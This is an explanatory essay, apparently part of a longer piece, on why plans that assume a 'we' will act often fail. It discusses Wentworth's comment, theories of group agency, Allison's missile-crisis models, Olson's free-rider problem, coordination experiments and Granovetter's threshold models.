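# Why plans that assume a group will act together often fail

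## The claim that plans made for "we" fail

People who want to change something large tend to write plans for what "we" should do, such as reform the profession, cut emissions or slow down a dangerous technology. The "we" is a company, a movement or a set of governments that the writer does not run. Such plans are group plans, meaning that at least one step must come from a group the planner does not direct. In a unilateral plan, the planner can take all of the steps, and other people's actions are included only as predictions. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in a short forum comment in December 2022 that group plans are a common way to achieve nothing, because the planner treats a wish about what others will do as a choice the planner can make.

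For example, a chemist who is tired of repeating other people's failed experiments ends a conference talk by saying "we should publish our negative results". The audience applauds, several people tell her she is right, and she writes an editorial with the same message. A year later, the journals look the same. Nobody had argued against her, but no particular person had anything new to do after the talk, or a new reason to do it.

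Offices have a small version of this problem. SmartBrief's *"We" are the problem*, a column for managers, criticizes the "unaccountable we" and advises a manager who hears "we oughta" in a meeting to reply "you're gonna". That can work because the manager directs the person across the table, but the chemist has no one to direct. Her reasoning is closer to the pattern that Metanexus' essay *What if everybody didn't?* summarizes as "Our problems would be solved if everybody did X. Therefore do X." The essayist's example is a libertarian friend who wants everyone to take responsibility for their own actions. The essayist grants that society might run better if everyone did, but answers that not everyone will.

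### Wentworth's comment

Wentworth works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do roughly any intellectual work a human can do. In 2021 he published a research programme called *The Plan*. Its first two steps were to sort out the basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. The other two steps, an ellipsis and "profit!", were a joke. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working before AGI killed everyone.

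He posted a progress report, *The Plan* (2022), on 1 December 2022. A reader asked underneath it whether he was still on the path of figuring out agency and then training up an aligned AGI unilaterally. The same reader wondered whether the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded AI safety work, had changed his expectation that "us-in-the-future" would have the money for it. So there was a "we" in the question already. Wentworth replied that "unilaterally" did not quite describe his plans, and then explained what he was trying to avoid. He wrote it as running prose. In order, the premises are these:

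1. The plan works only if some group acts.
2. The group is not going to follow the plan.
3. The group usually could not carry out the plan even if every member wanted to, because nearly all organisations of more than ten people are too dysfunctional.
4. The planner has treated other people's actions as choosable, when they are outside the planner's control.
5. The planner's effort therefore goes into promoting the plan symbolically, with actions that have a political flavour and do not lead the group to act.

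He concluded that a planner should choose only among his or her own actions and predict everyone else's.

A plan can still rely on other people if it forecasts what they will do. Wentworth's example is a paper he might write on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds would settle on the same concepts for describing the world. Complex systems theorists might read it and develop the theory further. He can decide to write the paper, but he can only forecast the theorists' interest. His forecast is not firm, since in both the comment and the update he speaks of *hoping* to catch their attention, and a planner may find it hard to tell a hope from a prediction. The update also has a better example, a 40% chance that the field of alignment would converge, within a year or two, on decoding the internal language of neural networks. That prediction is also about a group, but he gave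 a probability where a group planner would have written "should".

Wentworth uses the word "plan" in an unusual way. Two months earlier, in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he had argued that people should treat a plan mainly as a prediction. He contrasted this with a high-school student who wants to be a doctor and treats the plan as a target, working at each stage to make the next step happen, from college to medical school to residency. In *The Plan* (2023) he added that he was not really trying to make his own plan happen. He thinks of many plans as possible trajectories and works on the obstacles that most of them share.

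The student's case also shows how little may separate a group plan from a unilateral one. An admissions committee, which no applicant directs, decides who gets in. If the student writes "get into medical school", the committee's decision looks like the student's own. If the student writes "apply, with grades that usually get people in", the plan separates the student's action from a forecast of the committee's decision. That makes it unilateral, though the student does the same things each week. Control also depends on the planner, which Wentworth allowed for by calling other people's actions uncontrollable relative to the planner's actual capabilities. A health minister who writes "hospitals will report infections" may be choosing among things she can do, but a nurse who writes the same sentence is not.

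### What follows from the premises

Wentworth said that thinking in terms of "we" is one of the most common ways he sees people fail, but little follows from this about how often group plans fail. If 90 of 100 plans were group plans, the other 10 were unilateral, and half of each kind failed, 45 of the 50 failures would be group plans. An observer who looked only at failures would blame the "we", although group plans failed no more often than unilateral ones.

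He also restricted the claim to plans for some "we" that is not going to follow them. It is close to a truism that a plan has no effect when the people it depends on ignore it. The broader case against group plans depends heavily on a claim he makes in parentheses, that "approximately 100%" of organisations above ten people are too dysfunctional to do what their members want. If true, that would make most group plans hopeless from the start.

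Promotion can also be worthwhile when the planner can't count on the group to act. The chemist can write an editorial by herself, and if it raises from 2% to 5% the chance that a major journal changes its rules, it belongs in a good unilateral plan. Wentworth would not object, since he counts spreading knowledge and training people among the things he can do himself. He objects to promotion that won't lead the group to act, though useful and useless promotion can look identical from outside.

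### Unwilling members, dysfunctional organisations and mistaken planners

Within a few sentences, Wentworth moved between three explanations of why nothing happens: the members will not act, their organisation cannot act, and the planner has misjudged what he or she controls. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each could be true without the others, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the rest.

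Members may be unwilling to do their part even though they all want the result. Suppose there are ten laboratories in the chemist's field, and that writing up a failed experiment takes a laboratory three days and saves each of the other nine one day. If all ten write up their failures, each spends three days and saves nine. But any one laboratory does better still by not writing up its own, because it saves three days and can still read what the others publish. This is a collective action problem, in which all members gain if all contribute, but each does better by leaving the work to others. A coordination problem is milder, because each member will do their part if they expect enough others to do theirs. For example, if the laboratories are happy to file their failures and only need to agree on a database, each will use the one it expects enough of the others to use.

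To find out whether members are willing, an observer has to look at what they stand to gain and what they did the last time somebody asked. The two problems also need different solutions, since reassurance may settle the choice of database but won't help with the three days.

Suppose the chemists' professional society votes unanimously to open a register of failed experiments. The vote goes to a committee, the committee waits for a budget, the member who drafted the motion changes jobs, and the register never opens. This is organisational dysfunction, in which a group fails to carry out a decision that its members support. Showing that it is common would require cases in which the members were clearly willing. Such cases are hard to identify, because a member who quietly opposes a decision has reason to blame the delay on budgets and committees.

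Wentworth's later writing on organisations does not supply such cases. In *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024) he proposed that managers mostly want dominance-status, a place in a one-dimensional pecking order. Newcomers tend to enter it near the bottom. He cited an experiment that moved male rhesus monkeys one at a time into an established group, where each ranked below five of the six original members. A manager can therefore rise by hiring subordinates, and will keep hiring until the budget runs out.

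The animal studies are evidence that rankings exist and that newcomers start low, but not evidence of what managers want. For that step Wentworth relied on a psychological theory, and he said he was not "super-confident" in the model as a whole. Even if the model is right, it doesn't explain why plans fail when every member is willing, because it holds that large organisations neglect their stated goals when managers have a different goal. One item on his list might still apply in an organisation where everybody wanted the plan to succeed, which is that managers become bottlenecks because departments that need to work together have to communicate through them.

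Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) discusses a case closer to the pure one. The alignment proposal HCH would have a person answer a hard question by consulting copies of themselves, who could consult further copies, and so on without limit. Copies of one well-meaning person ought to want much the same thing, but Wentworth called the scheme an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail in basically the same ways as real bureaucracies, for basically the same reasons. Those reasons can hardly be the ones he gave in 2024, unless the copies would compete with each other for rank.

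The mistake lies in the planner's reasoning, so whether a plan succeeds is poor evidence of whether the planner made it. Suppose the chemist thinks her editorial has a one in twenty chance of persuading a major journal, and writes it anyway because that chance is worth an evening's work. If the journal ignores her, her plan has failed but she has made no error. A colleague who mistakes the applause for a commitment and announces a starting date has made the error, even if the journals happen to change their rules that month. To find out how common the mistake is, a researcher would have to record what planners believed beforehand, including what odds they gave and whether they had thought about what to do if the group didn't act. Wentworth calls a plan based on this mistake a "fabricated option", a course of action that seems available only because the planner has left out a constraint, and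 an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval and commits nobody to anything.

His conclusion corrects only this mistake. Choosing only among one's own actions does not make the ten laboratories more generous or the society's committee quicker. How unwilling or dysfunctional a group is affects only how much harm the mistake does.

### The missing comparison and the 100% figure

Wentworth's comment is a few paragraphs in a discussion thread. He offered no cases, counts or references, which is normal for a comment, but it means his argument is one experienced person's impression of why people around him fail. He also didn't compare group plans with unilateral ones, which fail too.

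His own programme is an example. In 2021 he expected or hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which "some engineers will come along" and apply them. In the 2022 update he reported that the algorithms for simulated environments "basically didn't happen", and that conferences, workshops and training other researchers had taken up much of his time. The plan stalled on his own work, before the engineers' part could begin.

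He had also estimated privately in 2021 that the core concepts would take about three years and the whole plan about eight. In *The Plan* (December 2025), he described one rigorous foothold on the central problem and said that the main work now was to find the next. That is slower than his private estimate, though he had expected the theoretical and practical stages to overlap. It does not count heavily against him, because research is often slow and he had given odds only a little better than even. But it does mean that judging the advice to plan unilaterally requires comparing the success rate of unilateral plans with that of group plans.

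The figure of approximately 100% cannot be literally true. Airlines and hospitals employ far more than ten people and carry out decisions every day. Wentworth's own later examples of lean, effective companies also had more than ten people. He recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion, and he put the core office of Berkshire Hathaway at 20 to 30. In the same essay, he conceded that competition significantly disciplines some industries, including restaurants and high-frequency trading.

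A more charitable reading applies the figure only to plans that require an organisation to do something burdensome outside its existing routines. That is probably closer to what he meant, since his subject was whether large AI companies would cooperate to build an aligned AGI. Someone could test this narrower hypothesis by collecting decisions of that kind that members had agreed on and counting how many the organisation carried out.

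## Which groups can act as one

When a chemist says "we should publish our negative results", "we" could mean the ten laboratories in her field, their professional society, or everyone who runs experiments. Only some of these groups could make that decision. The society has a voting process and a budget, which the ten laboratories lack, though they could set up a body that has both.

People can produce a result together without deciding to. If chemists stop submitting papers to an expensive journal, each because her own budget has run out, the journal may close even though none of them intended that. Those chemists are an aggregate, people whose separate acts add up. Three chemists who agree to pool their failed runs in a spreadsheet, and who each keep it up because the others do, are acting jointly. A professional society is a group agent, because its officers, rules and votes let it form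 decisions and act on them as a single body. It can decide on matters as different as a spreadsheet and a lawsuit, and it can keep making decisions after its founders retire.

Philip Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) uses a beach rescue to distinguish joint action from group agency. A child is drowning, nobody can reach it alone, and strangers form a human chain into the water. Pettit, a philosopher, asks what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been in danger on a crumbling cliff. An observer could guess what such helpful people might do, but there may be no fact about what the group would have done, because it had no procedure for choosing a plan. A company or a church has such procedures, so the same question about it usually has an answer, even if its staff have since changed.

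The difference matters most for plans that take years. A planner who gets ten laboratories to join in once, on an obvious task, has something like the human chain. When circumstances change, the laboratories will need a way to decide what to do next, and they won't have one unless somebody has built it.

Some cases fall between an aggregate and joint action. *Implicit Coordination* (Martens and Roelofs, 2019) describes a brand whose sales suddenly drop after news of its bad business practices. A few customers react to the news itself. Others get the impression that people around them are avoiding the brand, and they cut back too, partly to do the right thing and partly to look good. The result resembles a boycott that nobody called. The example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a group with no way of deciding may still change its behaviour. A planner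 can try to start or forecast such a change but can't order it.

### Strangers on a train

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held asked whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible for failing to act. In her best-known case, a few passengers in a subway car watch one person beat up another. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, uses a version in which the attacker is stronger than any one passenger but any two could stop him. Held thought we would blame the passengers as a group for doing nothing if the right action was obvious to any reasonable person. She also thought every member would share this blame, though perhaps very unequally.

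Schmid doubts that the blame can fall on every passenger, because it is hard to say what each is guilty of. No passenger could have subdued the attacker alone, and none had a duty to get badly hurt trying. Each could, however, have tried to organise the others. Held had come close to this view, allowing that every passenger might be to blame for not turning the collection into an organised group, though none was to blame for not doing what such a group should have done.

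Schmid then imagines a passenger who does try. She calls the police and asks the other passengers to help her. They avoid her eyes, and the beating goes on until the police arrive at the next station. The passengers, including her, still failed to act as a group, but she did nothing wrong. Schmid concludes that the failure belongs to all of them together, as long as they were jointly aware of what was happening, but that those who refused are to blame for it.

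That conclusion is controversial, because it is strange to blame something that can't act. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, denies that random groups are group agents, since they have no established decision procedure and no identity apart from their members. In her view, some of them might still be able to act jointly. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports the philosopher Stanley Bates's objection that the groups in Held's thought experiments already discuss what to do together and have at least an informal way of deciding. If he is right, we can learn little from Held's examples about people who have no way of deciding together.

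A planner can ignore the question of blame and still use Held's distinction between organising a group and doing what only the organised group can do. The woman on the train could ask for help, but she could not control the answer. Her case was also much easier than the chemist's, because she needed one other person, who could see the danger as well as she could and only had to nod. The chemist needs nine laboratories in different places to agree to work that would take each of them three days.

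Some apparent group failures involve actions that don't require a group. CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies Held's argument to train passengers who, by its account, did not help a woman under attack. It holds them responsible partly because they could have called the police. Any passenger with a phone could have done that alone, so this criticism applies to each of them individually.

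### What a group agent needs

Pettit and the philosopher Christian List gave the most influential account of group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their account, an agent has goals, forms some picture of its surroundings, and acts on its goals in light of that picture, fairly reliably and in varied circumstances. A simple robot that finds fallen bottles on a table and sets them upright would qualify. A group can also qualify. It consists of people who follow certain procedures, with no additional mind beyond theirs, and List describes the account's foundations as "individualistic" in *Group agency and social ontology*.

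The members have to go along with those procedures knowingly, but they don't have to like doing so. Pettit gives the case of workers who take a job because the alternative is starvation. They still help to make up the company, because they knowingly do what their roles require. This helps to explain why a company can act on a decision that many of its staff dislike, while a crowd of enthusiasts may do nothing.

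The group also needs what Pettit calls a voice, a person or process whose word settles what the group thinks and intends. If the rules give the society's president that authority, her announcement that the society will open a register makes this the society's intention, whatever the members' private opinions. It also lets the society commit itself, because the society can't later claim to have been mistaken about what it intended. The society can go further and promise not to change its mind. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could get its voice from a single spokesperson or from a majority vote. Majority voting seems fairer, but it can fail even when every member votes honestly.

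Suppose the chemists' society leaves the register to a board of three. The board's rules allow it to open the register only if the society can afford it (p) and chemists are willing to use it (q). The members vote on p, on q, and on whether both are true.

| | The society can afford it (p) | Chemists will use it (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editor | Yes | No | No |
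| President | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's votes are consistent. The treasurer accepts both conditions and so accepts the combination, while the editor and the president each reject one condition and so reject the combination. But the board has voted, two to one each time, that the society can afford the register, that chemists will use it, and that these are not both true. It can't act on all three votes, because the first two require it to open the register and the third forbids it. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

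The chair could avoid the contradiction by holding fewer votes. The register opens if she asks only about the two conditions and then applies the rule, but stays closed if she asks only about the combination. The three members hold the same opinions in both cases, so a list of those opinions isn't enough to predict what the board will do. Petersson makes this point against the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who had suggested that such a list would explain a collection's behaviour. A planner who surveys a profession and finds two-thirds support for each part of a proposal can't infer that most of the profession supports the whole.

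A cleverer voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet four reasonable demands at once when the questions are logically connected in this way:

1. The rule works for any set of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
2. It always gives the group a consistent answer to every question.
3. It counts all members equally.
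4. It settles each question only by the opinions on that question, and in the same way for every question.

The proof for a board of three starts from the third and fourth demands, which mean that only the number of supporters can determine whether the board accepts a claim. In the table, "p", "q" and "not both" have two supporters each, and their opposites have one each. If the board accepts the claims with two supporters, it accepts "p", "q" and "not both", which contradict each other. If it instead accepts the claims with one supporter, it denies p, denies q and accepts that both are true, which is also a contradiction.

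A group that functions therefore has to give something up. It can let one member decide, so that votes no longer count equally. It can require more than two-thirds support, which for a board of three means unanimity, but then it will often reach no decision. It can vote on the conditions and let the rule determine the rest. Or it can use what Pettit calls a straw vote, in which members vote on each question, check the result against earlier votes, and, if they conflict, talk until they agree which vote to drop. If nobody gives way, the group has failed as an agent and may have to dissolve.

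Two people can sometimes act as one just by talking. Heal (2024), in *On Discussing What We Should Do*, imagines a couple who disagree about going paragliding together and talk through their hopes and fears. She argues that the two of them together are asking "what should we do?", and that they need no formal organisation to do so. She leaves larger groups as a further topic. Three hundred chemists can't hold that conversation, so a group that size has to rely more on its rules.

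When a board votes on the conditions and applies the rule, it opens a register that two of its three members think it shouldn't open. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group agent can hold views of its own, which can't be worked out from its members' views question by question. Critics reply that members will not vote honestly if they can predict the result. The editor, who thinks chemists won't use the register, could keep it closed by also claiming that the society can't afford it, because the first condition would then fail by two votes to one. The members' aims would explain this result without any need for a separate group mind.

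The criticism is a good reason to be careful about treating a board like a person. But the society still differs from the ten laboratories, because the editor had to get her way through the society's voting procedure, and the result binds the treasurer, who disagreed with it.

### Three explanations of one blockade

Governments have all the institutions of a group agent, and people often talk about what Washington wants or what Beijing intends. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison examined how well treating a government as a single agent explains what it does. He studied the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade instead of bombing the sites.

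Allison compared the problem to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. A viewer would assume that each side had one player with one plan. But several semi-independent organisations might be moving the pieces, each following its own routine, or a few players with different aims might be bargaining over every move.

His first model treats the government as one rational actor that compares its options and picks the best. Under this model, the United States chose the blockade because doing nothing would have left the missiles in place and an attack could have started a war. The blockade showed resolve and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

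The second model focuses on what the large organisations inside the government were set up to do. Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether the Air Force could destroy the missiles in a small, precise strike. The Air Force based its answer on its existing plans for a much larger attack and on a classification of the missiles as "mobile", which implied that some might have moved before the bombers arrived. It could not promise to destroy them all. So the precise strike looked worse than it might have been, and the blockade looked better, partly because of how the Air Force normally prepared for war.

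The third model explains the decision as the result of bargaining among officials. Several advisers, and at first Kennedy himself, leaned towards an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued for the blockade, and the president's brother Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. In Allison's account, it mattered who was on each side, because the president's closest advisers came to favour the blockade while people he trusted less kept pressing for the strike. A different group of officials might have made a different choice.

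The Cuban missile crisis is a hard test for Allison's second and third models, which explain government decisions by organizational routine and internal rivalry. A small group of men made the decision under the threat of nuclear war, which is about as close as a government gets to acting as one. If routine and rivalry shaped even that decision, they probably matter more in ordinary policy, where fewer people are watching. But this argument depends on how well the models explain the crisis, and later scholars have found serious faults in them.

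Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, call Allison's book a landmark but criticise its models. They find it hard to tell what each model assumes, and they argue that several key claims in the organisational model are logically wrong. They consider the rational-actor model much too simple, mainly because it neglects how uncertain governments are about each other's motives and capabilities, and the bargaining model in some ways too complex to yield clear predictions. They also classify policymaking models by how many decision-makers there are, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. The organisational and bargaining models can fall into the same category, with many imperfectly rational people pursuing conflicting goals, so evidence for one is hard to distinguish from evidence for the other.

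Allison published a revised edition with Philip Zelikow in 1999. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the old conceptual problems unresolved.

Bendor and Hammond also consider a case that Allison mostly passed over, a government whose officials all want the same thing. They argue that these officials would still struggle if each saw a different part of the situation and the information was unreliable, because somebody would have to work out who should tell what to whom. Wentworth makes a similar but stronger claim, that a group may be unable to carry out a plan that all its members support, whereas Bendor and Hammond say only that the task is hard.

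The models are still useful as a list of questions. A planner who expects "the government" to adopt a rule can ask whether the rule serves the country's interests, which agency already has a procedure for it, and which officials would have to win an argument for it. A forecast based only on the first question is likely to be overconfident.

### Companies, states, researchers and humanity

"We" in a plan can mean any of these, and a reader can tell them apart by asking who could decide, whom the decision would bind, and what would enforce it.

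In a company, the directors or the managers they appoint can make decisions that bind the staff. Managers can withhold pay or dismiss people, and courts will hold the company to its contracts. So when a plan depends on a company publishing its safety tests, there are people who can decide to do it. Their decision doesn't bind the company's competitors. A planner who works there as an engineer can't make the decision herself and can only try to persuade the people who can.

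A state can bind far more people than a company can, and it has police and courts to enforce its laws. Its promises to other states are weaker because no higher court can reliably enforce them. Pettit thinks a group can sometimes hold itself to a promise because a reputation for reliability is valuable, but elections can replace the people who care about that reputation. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined it in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time acting as a group agent with the authority to decide. A planner who took the 2021 decision as a lasting commitment would have treated the state as a person with a settled mind, even though elections could change who decided for it every four years.

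The research community can't decide anything. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* uses climate scientists' belief in human-caused climate change as an example of an aggregate attitude, a summary of what the individual scientists think. Such a summary can be accurate and important, and a government may act on it, but it doesn't commit any scientist to do anything. A petition signed by thousands of researchers doesn't commit them either, unless they have also agreed to something that others can hold them to.

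Parts of the research community can decide, however. In 2004 a small committee of medical journal editors announced that their journals would stop considering clinical trials that researchers had not registered publicly at the outset. The editors had the authority to set this rule for anyone who wanted to publish with them, and they could enforce it by rejecting papers. The chemist might do better to write to the editors of the three journals her field most wants to publish in than to address the whole field, because an editor who agreed with her could change a rule.

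Humanity has no body that can decide for it. The United Nations General Assembly includes almost every state, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can bind member states, but any of its five permanent members can block a decision. Treaties bind the governments that join them. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties restrict trade in those chemicals with any country that stays out. Humanity acted to protect the ozone layer in the sense that nearly two hundred governments each decided to join. A planner in 1985 who wanted that result would have had to ask which governments might sign and what would get the others to join.

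## Why people who want the same result may not act together

Nearly two hundred governments joined the Montreal Protocol one at a time, each because joining served its own interests. But many groups whose members want the same result never act together, often because they face a collective action problem or a coordination problem.

### When each member does better by holding back

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a shared interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it. Suppose a group has 50 members, and each $100 contribution produces $500 of benefit, split equally among them. The contributor pays $100 and gets back $10.

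Suppose a group has 50 members, and each $100 contribution gives every member a $10 benefit. If everyone contributes, each member receives $500 and ends up $400 ahead. But a member who keeps her money while the other 49 pay ends up $490 ahead. If she is the only one who pays, she loses $90. Contributing leaves her $90 worse off whatever the others do.

Her share shrinks as the group grows. In a group of four she would get back $125, so she would contribute even if the others did not. With five members she would break even, and with more she would lose money. Olson added that a large group is less likely to have a member who gains enough to pay the full cost alone, and that large groups cost more to organise. People in a small group also notice who hasn't paid.

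Members may not benefit equally. If one of the 50 members receives 40% of the benefit, she gets back $200 for each $100 she contributes, so she will pay even if nobody else does, and the other 49 will share the rest of the benefit for free. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. A planner might therefore look for a laboratory that wastes so much time repeating other people's failed experiments that it would run a register of them by itself.

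When no member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone, Olson's main remedy was the selective incentive, a reward that only contributors receive or a penalty that only non-contributors suffer. For example, when a trade union wins higher wages, workers in the plant who pay no dues get them too. Unions responded by offering insurance to members and, where they could, making membership compulsory. From 1947 to 1951, American workers could vote by secret ballot on whether to make membership compulsory, and about nine in ten votes favoured it. That is consistent with Olson's argument, because a worker can sensibly refuse to pay dues alone and still vote for a rule that makes everybody pay.

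But somebody has to provide the incentive. A member who chases up late dues takes on the work and the unpleasantness, while everyone benefits, so each member has the same reason to avoid enforcing the rule as to avoid paying the dues. Olson's remedy works best for groups that already have an organisation to run it, and a planner who is trying to create an organisation can't assume that one exists.

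Olson's claim about size has weaker support than his claim about free-riding because the first depends on members having to divide the $500. If each contribution instead improves a law, every member might gain $10 whether the group has 50 members or 5,000. A contributor still loses $90, but her loss doesn't grow with the group.

Esteban and Ray (2001) modelled groups that compete for a prize and found that larger groups often have the advantage. One reason is that work usually gets harder as a person does more. Suppose a campaign needs 20 hours of work and each person's burden is the square of the hours they work. Two people who work ten hours each bear a burden of 100 apiece, while twenty people who work one hour each bear a burden of 1. When the burden rises at least that steeply, the larger group does better in their model even if the winners must divide the prize.

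People are also more generous than Olson's calculation predicts. In laboratory versions of his problem, they typically give around half of their money at first, then less as the rounds go on. His calculation is more accurate after this early generosity fades, which is the period that matters to a planner who needs years of contributions.

The chemist's society could try a selective incentive by letting only laboratories that file their failures read the register. Filing takes three days and each other laboratory's failures save one, so a laboratory gains two days by filing if five others do, but loses a day if only two do. Laboratories could no longer use the register without filing, but each would have to guess how many others would file.

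### When each member only doubts the others

Economists often call a coordination problem like this a stag hunt, after an example in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 discussion of how societies began. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit. But a hunter who stays at his post while another chases a rabbit goes home with nothing, so a hunter who doubts that the others will stay has a good reason to leave first.

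Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned the hunt into an experiment with Texas A&M undergraduates. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, without talking to the others. The payment for each round was

$0.60 + $0.20 × (the lowest number anyone in the group chose) − $0.10 × (the student's own number).

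If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number than the others, because a student who dropped from 7 to 6 while the others stayed at 7 would earn $1.20 instead of $1.30.

In all seven groups of 14 to 16 students, the lowest choice was 1, the lowest possible, in every round after the third. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that 72% of the students were choosing 1 within ten rounds. They understood the game, since 84% chose 7 at once when the experimenters made effort free, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, most students soon went back to 1.

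Pairs did much better when the same two people stayed together, and 12 of 14 such pairs settled on 7. When the experimenters gave students a new partner every round, their choices showed no clear trend, so a small group was not enough without a stable partner.

Choosing 7 becomes riskier as the group grows. Suppose each other player has a 95% chance of choosing 7 and otherwise chooses 1. In a pair, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average. In a group of 15, the chance that all 14 others choose 7 is about 49%, and choosing 7 earns about $0.69 on average. Choosing 1 earns a certain $0.70, so it is the sensible choice even though each of the others is very likely to choose 7. A player who asked what the group should do would choose 7, but she would need the other 14 to reason the same way.

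Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several such experiments. By the fifth round the groups stood as follows:

| People in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
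| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Some of these rows are based on few groups, but the trend is clear. This makes it puzzling that large companies coordinate on far more complicated things than a number from 1 to 7. Weber's explanation was that most of these companies started small.

He tested this by growing groups in the laboratory. Five groups that started with 12 people all fell to 1. In nine others, two people played several rounds together, and then new people joined, nearly always one at a time, until there were 12. The newcomers had seen the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everybody knew that they had. When they reached 12 people, three of these groups were still at 7, three had fallen to 1, and the other three were at 3, 4 and 5.

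Three other groups grew at the same pace, but their newcomers waited in a different room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. All three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. So slow growth worked only when newcomers could see that the group had kept its promises so far, and even then it failed a third of the time.

A group can also easily grow too fast. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let one participant in each group act as manager and decide when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly, and the lowest choice dropped. Two of them started again, added people more slowly, and reached groups of 12 with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

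A planner can apply this result on her own. The chemist could agree with one other laboratory to share failed experiments, do it for six months, and then show the record to a third. She would be choosing only her own actions, though she would still have to predict what her first partner would do. The method suits the laboratories only if each wants to file its failed experiments when the others do. If they would rather read the register without filing, newcomers who see a good record will learn that they can read plenty without filing anything.

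The minimum-effort game is also unusually harsh, because one timid player spoils the result for everyone. Many projects can survive a few absences. Van Huyck and his colleagues ran a related game in which pay depended on the group's median choice, so one low number did little damage. According to Crawford, with three minor exceptions, these groups settled at the median of their first round instead of falling to the lowest choice. In a project that works this way, a planner's best chance to influence the outcome may come at the launch.

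### Why small differences decide what a crowd does

The players in these experiments all faced the same payments, but people in real groups differ in how many others must act before they will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) calls this number a person's threshold. Its main example is a riot, but Granovetter also meant the model to cover strikes, the adoption of new technologies and leaving a boring lecture.

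Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

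The two crowds have 99 of their 100 people in common, and their average thresholds differ by only 0.01. A newspaper would still describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens who had watched a lunatic.

Suppose each person joins once a certain share of the group, their threshold, has joined. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r be the share who have already joined. At the next step, the share who have joined is F(r), and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Small changes in the shape of F can greatly change the share who end up joining.

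The same thing can happen without the contrived row of thresholds from 0 to 99. Granovetter also gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he spread the thresholds out, the crowd still stopped at about six people or fewer until the standard deviation reached about 12.2, when it jumped to nearly everyone. He could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

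Chance can have the same effect. He imagined a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, with random crowds of 100 gathering there. About 37% of those crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no riot would start. Another 14% or so would stop at one rioter. The same city could therefore have a riot one week and none the next, even though nobody's threshold had changed.

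Macy and Evtushenko credit the paper with shifting attention from a group's average level of support to how that support is distributed. This complicates Wentworth's advice to predict what other people will do, because a planner would normally predict a group's behaviour by asking its members what they think. A survey might find that laboratories would, on average, join a register once three others had. That average is consistent with every laboratory joining and with none joining. A forecast that reflected this uncertainty might give a 40% chance of near-universal use, a 50% chance of almost none and a small chance of anything in between.

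In Granovetter's model, any second rioter in the crowd that stopped at one would have brought in the two people with a threshold of 2, and those four rioters would have started the chain again. A planner who joins early could be that second person, and so bring in many others.

She can't count on it, though, because the chain can break at any link. When Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which people gave extra weight to what their friends did, the crowd that should have produced 100 rioters most often produced one. Granovetter also assumed people's thresholds rather than measuring them. His model shows that nearly identical groups can behave in opposite ways, but not how often real groups are that sensitive to small differences.

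### Groups that govern themselves

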